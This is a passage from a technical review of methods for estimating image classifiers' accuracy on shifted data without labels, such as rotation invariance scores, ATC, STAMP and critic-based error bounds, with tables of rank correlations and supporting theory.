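The training method and architecture also matter. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, NI had a rho of 0.825 for models with standard training and between 0.728 and 0.798 for four training methods designed to cope with shifted data.

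On the two medical sets in the table, models with higher NI tended to be less accurate. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and a classifier must detect tumours. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and its test images all come from women who are ill, so they share one correct label. A model that calls them all healthy is always wrong, but its predictions are perfectly stable, which could explain the result on CheXpert. Yu and colleagues suggest a related cause, that models are overconfident on such groups because they have learned misleading associations. Camelyon17 is not limited to one label, so its result needs another explanation. Rotating a tissue image does not change its label, but it is unknown whether EI would do better than NI on Camelyon17.

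A method can also have a high rho across the whole pool but rank the top models poorly. On one part of NICO++, a set of objects against unusual backgrounds, ATC had a rho of 0.952 across all the models but only 0.455 among the ten it ranked highest. The second figure matters more for picking the best model.

### The original experiments on neighbourhood invariance

NI looked stronger against ATC in its inventors' experiments. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, an earlier version of their study of NI, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) trained 268 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 or house numbers and tested them on related sets, including CIFAR-10.1 and handwritten digits. The results combine the CIFAR and digit sets, so they do not show how well NI does on CIFAR data alone.

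The table includes Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A tau of 0.750 means 87.5% of pairs are in the right order. R² is the share of the variance in accuracy that the estimates account for.

| Score | Kendall's tau on shifted data | R² | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NI with RandAugment | 0.750 | 0.892 | 3.97 |
| NI with flips and crops | 0.202 | 0.361 | 6.03 |
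| NI with erased patches | 0.205 | 0.303 | 5.97 |
| ATC | 0.542 | 0.629 | 4.38 |

The choice of alteration mattered more than the choice between NI and ATC. NI was clearly better than ATC with RandAugment, but with flips and crops or erased patches it ordered only about 60% of pairs correctly. A strong result for one alteration therefore does not carry over to another, and the NI results cannot replace tests of quarter turns.

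NI's tau also fell less than ATC's on shifted data, from 0.792 on ID data to 0.750, while ATC's fell from 0.692 to 0.542.

The average errors are harder to compare because NI's accuracy estimates used labels from the test set, while ATC's used only validation labels. Ng and colleagues produced NI's estimates by fitting a line to other models whose accuracy on the same test set they already knew. NI's 0.4-point advantage is small given these extra labels, but its advantage in ranking does not depend on the fitted line.

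### How much the pool of models matters

The 2025 study by Deng and colleagues compared twelve scores, including average confidence, DoC, ATC and the nuclear norm. It did not include EI. Averaged over three groups of test sets, the nuclear norm had the highest rho, 0.883, ahead of ATC at 0.760 and average confidence at 0.656. The difference was largest where confidence is misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, for example, rho was 0.220 for ATC and 0.939 for the nuclear norm.

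The study also tested the effect of unbalanced classes by removing images from ImageNet-C. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had fewer than 40% as many images as the most common one. The imbalance hardly affected average confidence or DoC.

The nuclear norm's success in this study is hard to reconcile with its poor results in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues. The table below gives rho for the same methods and test sets in three studies. Liu and colleagues tested the 140 TIMM models, the 2025 study tested 180 TIMM models and 90 vision-language models, and Yu and colleagues tested 109 models from another library, Torchvision.

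| Method and test set | 140 TIMM models | 180 TIMM and 90 vision-language models | 109 Torchvision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC, ImageNet-V2 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| ATC, ImageNet-R | 0.887 | 0.950 | 0.742 |
| ATC, ImageNet-A | 0.436 | 0.828 | 0.503 |
| ATC, ObjectNet | 0.860 | 0.962 | 0.794 |
| DoC, ImageNet-R | 0.862 | 0.953 | 0.338 |
| Nuclear norm, ImageNet-V2 | not tested | 0.939 | 0.260 |
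| Nuclear norm, ImageNet-R | not tested | 0.942 | 0.325 |

Only ATC on ImageNet-V2 gives the same result every time. On ObjectNet, EI's rho of 0.949 is well above ATC's in the same study but slightly below ATC's 0.962 in the larger pool. EI's largest advantage may therefore depend partly on which models were included.

Differences in training recipes are a likely cause of the low values for Torchvision. Some of its models use newer recipes with label smoothing, which lowers confidence, and others use older recipes without it. This mix makes confidence a poor guide to which model is better. ATC can adapt because it sets a threshold for each model, but the nuclear norm has no such correction. NI ignores confidence and has a rho of about 0.85 on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R in this pool. EI includes confidence, so it might do worse than NI here.

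### Ranking models before any new pictures arrive

All the methods so far need the new pictures, even if they do not need labels for them. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, rank models using ID images alone. They take pairs of images from the same class and pairs from different classes and compare the model's probabilities within each pair. Their score is

1 − (average squared distance for same-class pairs) / (average squared distance for different-class pairs)

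If the two averages are 0.2 and 1.0, the score is 0.8. A high score means the model's output depends mostly on the class and little on other differences between images. This resembles invariance, except that the second image is a different photograph rather than an altered copy. The method needs no labels for the new images, but it needs the classes of the ID images.

Across 27 ImageNet models, rho was 0.984 on ObjectNet, 0.928 on ImageNet-A, 0.911 on ImageNet-R and 0.905 on ImageNet-C. ID accuracy could explain much of this correlation. After Mahbub and Biswas accounted for it, the correlation was 0.949 on ObjectNet and 0.662 on ImageNet-C. The score therefore contains information beyond ID accuracy, though 27 models is a small sample.

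Because the score does not use the new pictures, it ranks the models in the same order for every test set. It can help operators choose a model before deployment, but it cannot be used to detect when a particular batch of pictures is unusually hard.

A second experiment, with 44 chest X-ray models, is closer to the rotation probe because one version of the score used rotated copies of X-rays. The main version used pairs of X-rays from the same patient. The table gives rho between the score and performance on X-rays from other sources, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) averaged over diseases.

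| Score | Models | VinDr-CXR | CheXpert | RSNA | MIMIC-CXR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-patient pairs | 44 | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.311 | 0.844 | 0.715 |
| Rotated copies | 31 | 0.860 | 0.758 | 0.430 | 0.790 | 0.709 |
| ATC | 44 | 0.448 | 0.442 | 0.229 | 0.402 | 0.380 |
| Agreement-on-the-line | 44 | 0.234 | 0.413 | 0.274 | 0.357 | 0.320 |
| AUROC on labelled ID images | 44 | 0.861 | 0.869 | 0.291 | 0.887 | 0.727 |

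Rotated copies did about as well as real pairs, although they were tested on fewer models. Both were far better than ATC and agreement, but neither was better on average than performance on labelled ID images. A tester who has those labels could rank the X-ray models just as well by using them directly.

The positive result for rotated copies on CheXpert does not contradict NI's rho of −0.786. Mahbub and Biswas tested how well models separate ill patients from healthy ones, while the benchmark by Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on ill women only.

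The new score takes about 12 seconds per model, and Mahbub and Biswas describe it as 8 times faster than ATC and 282 times faster than agreement. The second figure compares the new score's time for one model with agreement's time for all 44, which is 56 minutes, because agreement needs the whole pool. Per model, agreement takes 76 seconds, about six times as long as the new score.

### An upper limit on the error

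Some operators need a safe limit on the error more than a best guess. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, refine a method that provides one by training a second network, the critic. The critic learns to agree with the classifier on ID images and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. If even such a critic can find little to disagree about, the classifier's error on the new images should be limited. With n ID images and m new images, the limit holds with probability 1 − δ:

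error on new images ≤ ID error + D + √((n + 4m) × ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

Here D is the critic's rate of disagreement with the classifier on the new images minus its rate on the ID images. With 10,000 images of each kind and δ = 0.05, the last term is 2.7 percentage points. If the ID error is 8% and D is 15 points, the error on the new images is at most 25.7%.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the true labels disagree with the classifier no more than the critic does. Mishra and Liu also stop rewarding the critic for disagreeing about new images that look like ID images, because the classifier should be about as accurate on those as before. This gave tighter limits that remained reliable in their experiments. The method needs ID images and a new round of training for each classifier, so it requires far more computation than rotating the images, but EI provides no comparable limit.

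## Why invariance and accuracy rise together, and when they separate

A classifier is either right or wrong about an image, and it either keeps or changes its prediction when a tester rotates the image. Any labelled test set therefore divides into four groups. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 images:

| | Same prediction after rotation | Different prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 500 | 260 | 760 |
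| Wrong on the original | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

Prediction consistency counts the first column, so it is 0.56. Accuracy counts the first row, so it is 0.76. The 500 images in the top left cell belong to both and cancel out in the difference:

consistency − accuracy = (share given the same wrong class twice) − (share right at first and changed after the transformation)

In the example, this is 0.06 − 0.26 = −0.20.

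To see when consistency tracks accuracy across models, let A be a model's accuracy, s the share of its right predictions that survive the rotation, and w the share of its wrong predictions that it repeats. Then

consistency = sA + w(1 − A) = w + (s − w)A

In the example, s is 500/760 = 0.66 and w is 60/240 = 0.25. If every model in a pool had these values, consistency would be 0.25 + 0.41A and its correlation with accuracy would be exactly 1, even though no model kept right answers better than another. A strong correlation only requires that right predictions survive more often than wrong ones, and that s and w do not vary enough between models to hide the trend. It also helps if s rises with accuracy. Right predictions probably do survive more often, since they tend to have a larger lead over the runner-up.

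Part of the published correlation therefore follows from arithmetic alone. The same formula shows why the probe separates similar models poorly. Raising accuracy from 76% to 80% raises consistency by only 1.6 points, and this gain disappears if the transformation leaves 64% of the better model's correct predictions unchanged instead of 66%. If wrong predictions stay unchanged more often than correct ones, consistency falls as accuracy rises. This may explain the results on the CheXpert X-rays, where models with higher neighbourhood invariance were less accurate.

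Repeated mistakes make up a larger share of the unchanged predictions on a hard test set. At 20% accuracy, with the same s and w, 13% of the images keep a right prediction and 20% keep a wrong one, so mistakes make up 60% of the unchanged predictions. Effective invariance (EI) weights each unchanged prediction by its confidence. If confidence is typically 0.7 for right predictions and 0.3 for repeated mistakes, the mistakes contribute only 39% of the EI score. This could explain why EI tracks accuracy so much better than plain consistency does on ImageNet-Sketch.

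### Invariance as a cause of accuracy

The arithmetic does not rule out a causal link. A classifier that treats all four orientations alike can learn from one picture of a dog what another classifier would need four to learn. *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (Sokolić et al., 2017) uses this idea to bound the generalisation error, the gap between a classifier's error rate on its training images and its expected error rate on new images from the same source.

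They start from a base set of images X₀ and T transformations, one of which leaves the image alone. The full set X contains every transformed version of every base image. The size of a set is its covering number N, the smallest number of balls of radius γ/2 needed to cover it. For an invariant classifier with K classes and m training images, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

generalisation error ≤ √(2 ln 2 × K × N(X₀) / m) + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m)

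For a classifier that is not invariant, N(X) replaces N(X₀). If the transformations produce T well-separated copies of the base set, N(X) is at least T times N(X₀), so the first term is smaller by a factor of √T for the invariant classifier. Sokolić and colleagues conclude that invariance can reduce the error by up to this factor. The factor is 2 for the four right-angle orientations and 16 for the 256 ways to shift a 16-by-16 image with wrap-around. They suggest this difference may be why invariance to shifts matters more than invariance to quarter turns.

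The result depends on several assumptions:

- No transformation changes the correct class.
- The classifier's outputs are exactly the same for all transformed versions of an image.
- A small change in the image never changes the outputs by more than its own size.
- The classifier gets every training image right by a margin of at least γ.
- Two different transformations always produce images more than γ apart, and no transformation moves two images closer together.

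This theory fits ImageNet photographs poorly. They are mostly upright, so the set of images a classifier has to handle is hardly larger than the base set, and rotation invariance barely lowers the bound. Grayscale breaks the last assumption, because removing colour can make a red berry and a green leaf identical. The bound also applies only to new images from the same source, not to out-of-distribution test sets. And it is an upper limit on error, so a smaller bound for one classifier does not prove that its actual error is lower.

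The experiments support the theory when the data include rotated images. Sokolić and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by random multiples of 180, 90 or 45 degrees, which gives two, four or eight transformations. They compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that averages its features over all the rotated copies. The invariant network was always more accurate, especially with few training images, and the ratio of the two generalisation errors roughly followed √T. With many training images the ordinary network did better than the theory predicts, perhaps because it had learned some invariance by itself. The two networks did equally well when each digit's rotated copies were averaged into a single image, so that rotation no longer changed anything.

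They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for giving an image and its shifted or flipped copy different features. The penalty raised accuracy from 76.7% to 79.1% with 5,000 training images, and from 93.7% to 94.5% with all 50,000. Invariance can therefore improve accuracy, but these gains are small, and shifts and flips are common in ordinary photographs. Neither experiment tested whether learning to ignore a quarter turn helps a network classify upright photographs.

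### Better features as a common cause

A second possibility is that better training improves both accuracy and stability, with neither causing the other. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied the amount of pretraining data and the size of the network before fine-tuning on ImageNet. Increasing a large ResNet's pretraining data from 1 million to 13 million images and training ten times as long cut errors on most out-of-distribution sets by 20 to 30%. Replacing a ResNet-50 with this larger network cut them by 5 to 20%.

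They then tested the networks on SI-Score, a synthetic set of objects pasted onto new backgrounds at controlled angles, sizes and positions. More data and larger networks also made predictions less sensitive to an object's angle, although neither change was aimed at rotation. Because the pool of 150 ImageNet models mixes small networks with large, heavily pretrained ones, it would show a correlation between rotation invariance and accuracy even if neither affected the other.

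However, better features do not always mean more rotation invariance. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* compared trained and untrained versions of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using features from just before the final layer. Its measure is

invariance = (b − d) / b

where d is the distance between the features of an image and its transformed copy, and b is the corresponding distance when the transformed copy comes from a different, randomly chosen image. A value of 1 means the transformation changes nothing, and 0 means the copy is as far away as an unrelated picture. Training on ImageNet made the features more invariant to shifts and to changes in appearance, such as brightness, but less invariant to rotation and shear. An untrained network can only guess, while the trained ResNet-18 reaches about 70% accuracy. During training, then, accuracy rose and the rotation invariance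 of the features fell.

This counts against the idea that learning to recognise objects automatically teaches a network to ignore their orientation. It does not contradict the correlation across the 150 models, all of which were trained. EI also depends on the final prediction, which can stay the same even if the features change.

The study also tried to separate the effects of data, architecture and augmentation, and found that data mattered most. The transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than the ResNet, even before training and despite having no convolutional layers. Training on random crops instead of central ones raised the ResNet's accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1% but made its features only slightly more invariant to shifts, so monitoring invariance alone would have missed most of the benefit.

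To find which transformations matter in ImageNet, the study looked for those that best turn one image of a class into another image of the same class. Most of these transformations changed appearance, and they differed from class to class. This is a reason not to train every class for the same invariance, since ignoring colour may help a classifier recognise lifeboats but not green snakes.

### Accuracy on the line

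ID accuracy could also drive both invariance and OOD accuracy. If models that do better on ordinary test images also do better on shifted ones, any score that tracks ID accuracy will also correlate with OOD accuracy.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) documented this pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy on probit-scaled axes and fitted straight lines. The table gives R² for each line.

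| Training set | OOD test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |

The models ranged from modern networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours, which classifies an image by finding the most similar training images. Training for longer, using more CIFAR-10 images or changing the network's size moved a model along the same line. For comparison, rotation EI has an r of 0.936 on CIFAR-10.1, or an R² of 0.88. The pools and the scaling differ, but ID accuracy, when it is known, is clearly the better guide on such a test set. This fits the later finding that ATC and DoC, two estimates corrected with labelled ID images, beat EI on ImageNet-V2.

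The linear trend fails on some test sets. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from different hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread, although strong data augmentation reduced it. The trend was also weak for some corruptions, especially Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, and for one version of the iWildCam wildlife photographs. Kim, Sun and colleagues report in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that the linear trends become stronger if the models first adapt to the unlabelled test images.

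In a broader study, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and compared ID with OOD accuracy on 172 pairs of datasets. They found that the two accuracies don't typically follow a clear line, and they described four patterns. In some pairs, the two accuracies rose together. In others, networks with nearly the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies. In a third group, all the networks failed on the OOD set however well they did on the ID set. The remaining pairs had no clear trend.

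Across 172 pairs, they never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose, which suggests that this pattern is uncommon. However, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the class, can make the correlation negative. They also proved a lower limit on the OOD error of a linear classifier under these conditions.

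A label-free score would be most valuable where ID accuracy is a poor guide to OOD accuracy. Good results on ImageNet-V2 or CIFAR-10.1 do not show that a score works in such cases. On Camelyon17, neighbourhood invariance ranked the models largely in the wrong order, and EI has no published result on that dataset.

### Removing the effect of ID accuracy

Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related once a third has been taken into account. Let x be EI, y OOD accuracy and z ID accuracy. Then

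r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose EI correlates at 0.92 with OOD accuracy and 0.93 with ID accuracy, and the two accuracies correlate at 0.97. The numerator is 0.92 − 0.93 × 0.97 = 0.018 and the denominator is 0.089, so controlling for ID accuracy reduces the correlation between EI and OOD accuracy from 0.92 to 0.20. With 150 independent models, the 95% interval for this partial correlation would run from about 0.04 to 0.35.

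The partial correlation is very sensitive to the correlation between EI and OOD accuracy. If that correlation were 0.90 instead of 0.92, the partial correlation would be about −0.02, and at 0.94 it would be 0.42. Published correlations are rounded and come from different pools of models, so calculating the partial correlation requires all three values for every model instead.

Deng and colleagues had these values for their 150 models but did not report such a control. ObjectNet is the most promising dataset for finding independent information. Its published correlation with rotation EI is 0.982, and if the other two made-up values stay the same, the partial correlation would be 0.89. Mahbub and Biswas's proposed score also kept most of its correlation on ObjectNet after they adjusted for ID accuracy.

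Studies of other robustness measures have found much less. Wenzel and colleagues fitted a line from ID to OOD accuracy for each pair of datasets, then checked whether other measures could predict how far a network lay above or below the line. Measures taken on ID images added little. These included one they call invariance, which is based on differences between groups of images, not on rotation or colour. Djolonga and colleagues likewise found that once they knew each model's ImageNet accuracy, most robustness measures helped little in telling 12 groups of models apart.

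These findings apply only partly to EI, because EI is computed on the shifted images themselves. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other OOD sets did add considerable information beyond ID accuracy, and EI might do the same.

A partial correlation near zero would not disprove a causal effect either. If invariance raises ID accuracy, and whatever raises ID accuracy also raises OOD accuracy, then adjusting for ID accuracy removes part of the effect of invariance. The adjustment helps determine whether EI is worth computing when ID accuracy is already known. Testing whether invariance causally affects accuracy requires changing invariance while holding everything else fixed.

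### Invariance without accuracy

Invariance can easily be raised without raising accuracy. A classifier that confidently predicts "cat" for every picture has perfect invariance, but its accuracy is 10% on CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test images are cats, and 0.1% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, no right prediction changes and 90% of the images get the same wrong class twice, so by the identity, consistency exceeds accuracy by 0.90.

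Nobody would deploy such a classifier, but it matters for training. The penalty that Sokolić and colleagues used adds a term to the usual loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × Σ ‖f(x) − f(t(x))‖²

Here f(x) stands for the features of image x, the sum runs over the transformations t, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A network with constant features has zero penalty. With ten equally common classes, its classification loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if it gives every class the same probability. If λ is so large that every useful network has a total loss above 2.30, the constant network has the lowest total loss. Sokolić and colleagues used a λ of only 0.0001. Anyone who trains for invariance also needs the classification loss, and should check accuracy on labelled images while increasing λ.

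Some architectures are invariant by design. For quarter turns, one can run all four orientations of an image through the same network and average the outputs:

F(x) = (f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)) / 4

where R is a quarter turn. Rotating x only changes the order of the four terms, so F(Rx) = F(x). Every network built this way has a consistency of 1, however accurate it is. Its EI is simply its average confidence, because both predictions are identical. Rotation probes cannot compare such networks with each other, and comparing one of them with an ordinary network mostly reveals which of the two has the built-in symmetry.

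Deng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They expect that rotation-invariant networks could show a very different correlation, while their colour invariance might still follow the usual pattern. These architectures can still classify well, but the evidence for that is their accuracy, since their rotation invariance is built in. In tests by Lindner and colleagues, an architecture with built-in rotation symmetry correctly classified 84.1% of ordinary handwritten characters and 83.9% of rotated, sheared and rescaled ones, compared with 83.2% and 82.1% for an ordinary network trained on altered copies.

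Deng and colleagues also limit their conclusions to classification. A network that outlines the objects in a picture needs equivariance, meaning that its outlines should rotate when the picture does. Training it to give the same output for every orientation would make it worse.

### Turning images upright first

A classifier can also become almost invariant without retraining if a program first turns each image to a standard orientation. FoCAL, by Singhal and colleagues, makes eight versions of the image, rotated 45 degrees apart, and gives each an energy score. One part of the score is low if CLIP closely matches the version to one of the class names, and the other is low if Stable Diffusion, an image generator, can easily remove noise added to it. The classifier then receives only the version with the lowest energy, which is usually the most typical view.

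A quarter turn of the input hardly affects this procedure, since the eight candidates stay the same. Consistency under quarter turns should therefore be close to 1 for any classifier used with FoCAL. The table shows how FoCAL affects accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The rotated images are turned by a random multiple of 45 degrees, and the last column shows accuracy after undoing the rotation using the true angle.

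| Classifier | Alone, upright | Alone, rotated | With FoCAL, upright | With FoCAL, rotated | True angle undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
| Vision transformer | 79.4 | 58.8 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| CLIP | 77.1 | 67.0 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

FoCAL makes all three classifiers more invariant to rotation. They become much more accurate on rotated images but less accurate on upright ones. The ResNet-50 gains 13.4 points on rotated images and loses 8.9 on upright ones, so FoCAL raises its overall accuracy only if at least 40% of the images it receives resemble the rotated set. The break-even share is 35% for the transformer and 22% for CLIP.

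The loss comes from choosing the wrong orientation. Singhal and colleagues point out that the program may settle on a view that the classifier handles badly. A program that turned every picture upside down would be just as invariant as one that turned every picture upright. How often this happens depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained for use with such methods scored 96.5% on upright images with FoCAL, only 0.1 points less than when given the true angle. *RECON* (Urbano, Romero and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by correcting arbitrary standard orientations to match the natural poses in the data.

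The 2026 method of Lindner and colleagues stores the features of some training images and needs no image generator. It rotates a new image through 17 equally spaced angles and picks the angle at which its features are closest to those stored for the predicted class. On SI-Score's rotated objects, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%. Averaging the predictions over rotated copies gave 54.9%. Choosing the angle at which the classifier was most confident, according to a score computed from its outputs, gave only 48.3%.

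This method also harms images that need no correction. On unaltered handwritten characters, it lowered accuracy to 64.4%, well below the plain network's. Lindner and colleagues therefore added a gate that corrects an image only if its features look unusual. The gate preserves most of the original accuracy but misses some rotated images, so accuracy on rotated images is lower than when the program corrects everything. On the handwritten characters, switching between the plain network and one trained on altered images worked better than using a trained scoring network to turn the images back.

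These methods change invariance almost directly, so they are closer to an experiment than any correlation across models. They show that higher invariance can go with lower accuracy on upright images, the opposite of the trend among the 150 models. A developer who chose a system by its rotation score could easily pick an ungated version that does worse on most of the pictures it receives.

### Too much invariance

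An invariant classifier can miss a change that alters the correct label. If a classifier ignores colour and someone recolours an unripe strawberry red, its prediction will stay the same even though the correct label changes from "unripe" to "ripe". This is the reverse of the usual adversarial attack, which alters an image slightly so that the prediction changes but the true class does not. A test that treats every unchanged prediction as a success will count this failure as robustness.

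Invariance to rotation can also limit robustness against the usual attacks. Suppose u is an image of one class and v an image of another, and measure the distance between images as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. If a classifier gets both right, its decision boundary lies somewhere between them. An attacker can then cross it from at least one side with a change no larger than half their distance, ‖u − v‖/2. A classifier that must also get every rotated copy t(v) right has a lower limit:

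largest change it can withstand on all these images ≤ ½ × min ‖u − t(v)‖

The minimum runs over all rotations, including no rotation, so it cannot exceed ‖u − v‖. If the upright images are 10 units apart but a half turn brings v within 4 units of u, the limit falls from 5 to 2. For a 6 and a 9, the limit can fall almost to zero.

This argument concerns the best possible classifier. Real networks may be far below either limit, in which case training on rotated images need not make them easier to attack. Any loss of adversarial robustness should be largest for classes that look alike when rotated, such as soup bowls and domes, and small for classes that don't, such as trucks and frogs. Such a loss also need not lower accuracy on naturally shifted images. Wenzel and colleagues found that adversarial robustness and accuracy on shifted images were no longer linked once they accounted for in-distribution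 accuracy.

The loss of ordinary accuracy is better documented. Engstrom and colleagues found that training on randomly rotated ImageNet photographs can lower accuracy on unaltered images, and Singh and colleagues found the same for training on birds in altered colours. Someone who wants a more invariant classifier should therefore choose transformations class by class where possible, and stop when accuracy on labelled, unaltered images begins to fall.

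Training on rotated images makes the rotation score less informative, just as training on grey images does for the grayscale score. A developer can keep one transformation out of training and use it only for testing, but still needs to check that score against labelled images from the new setting.
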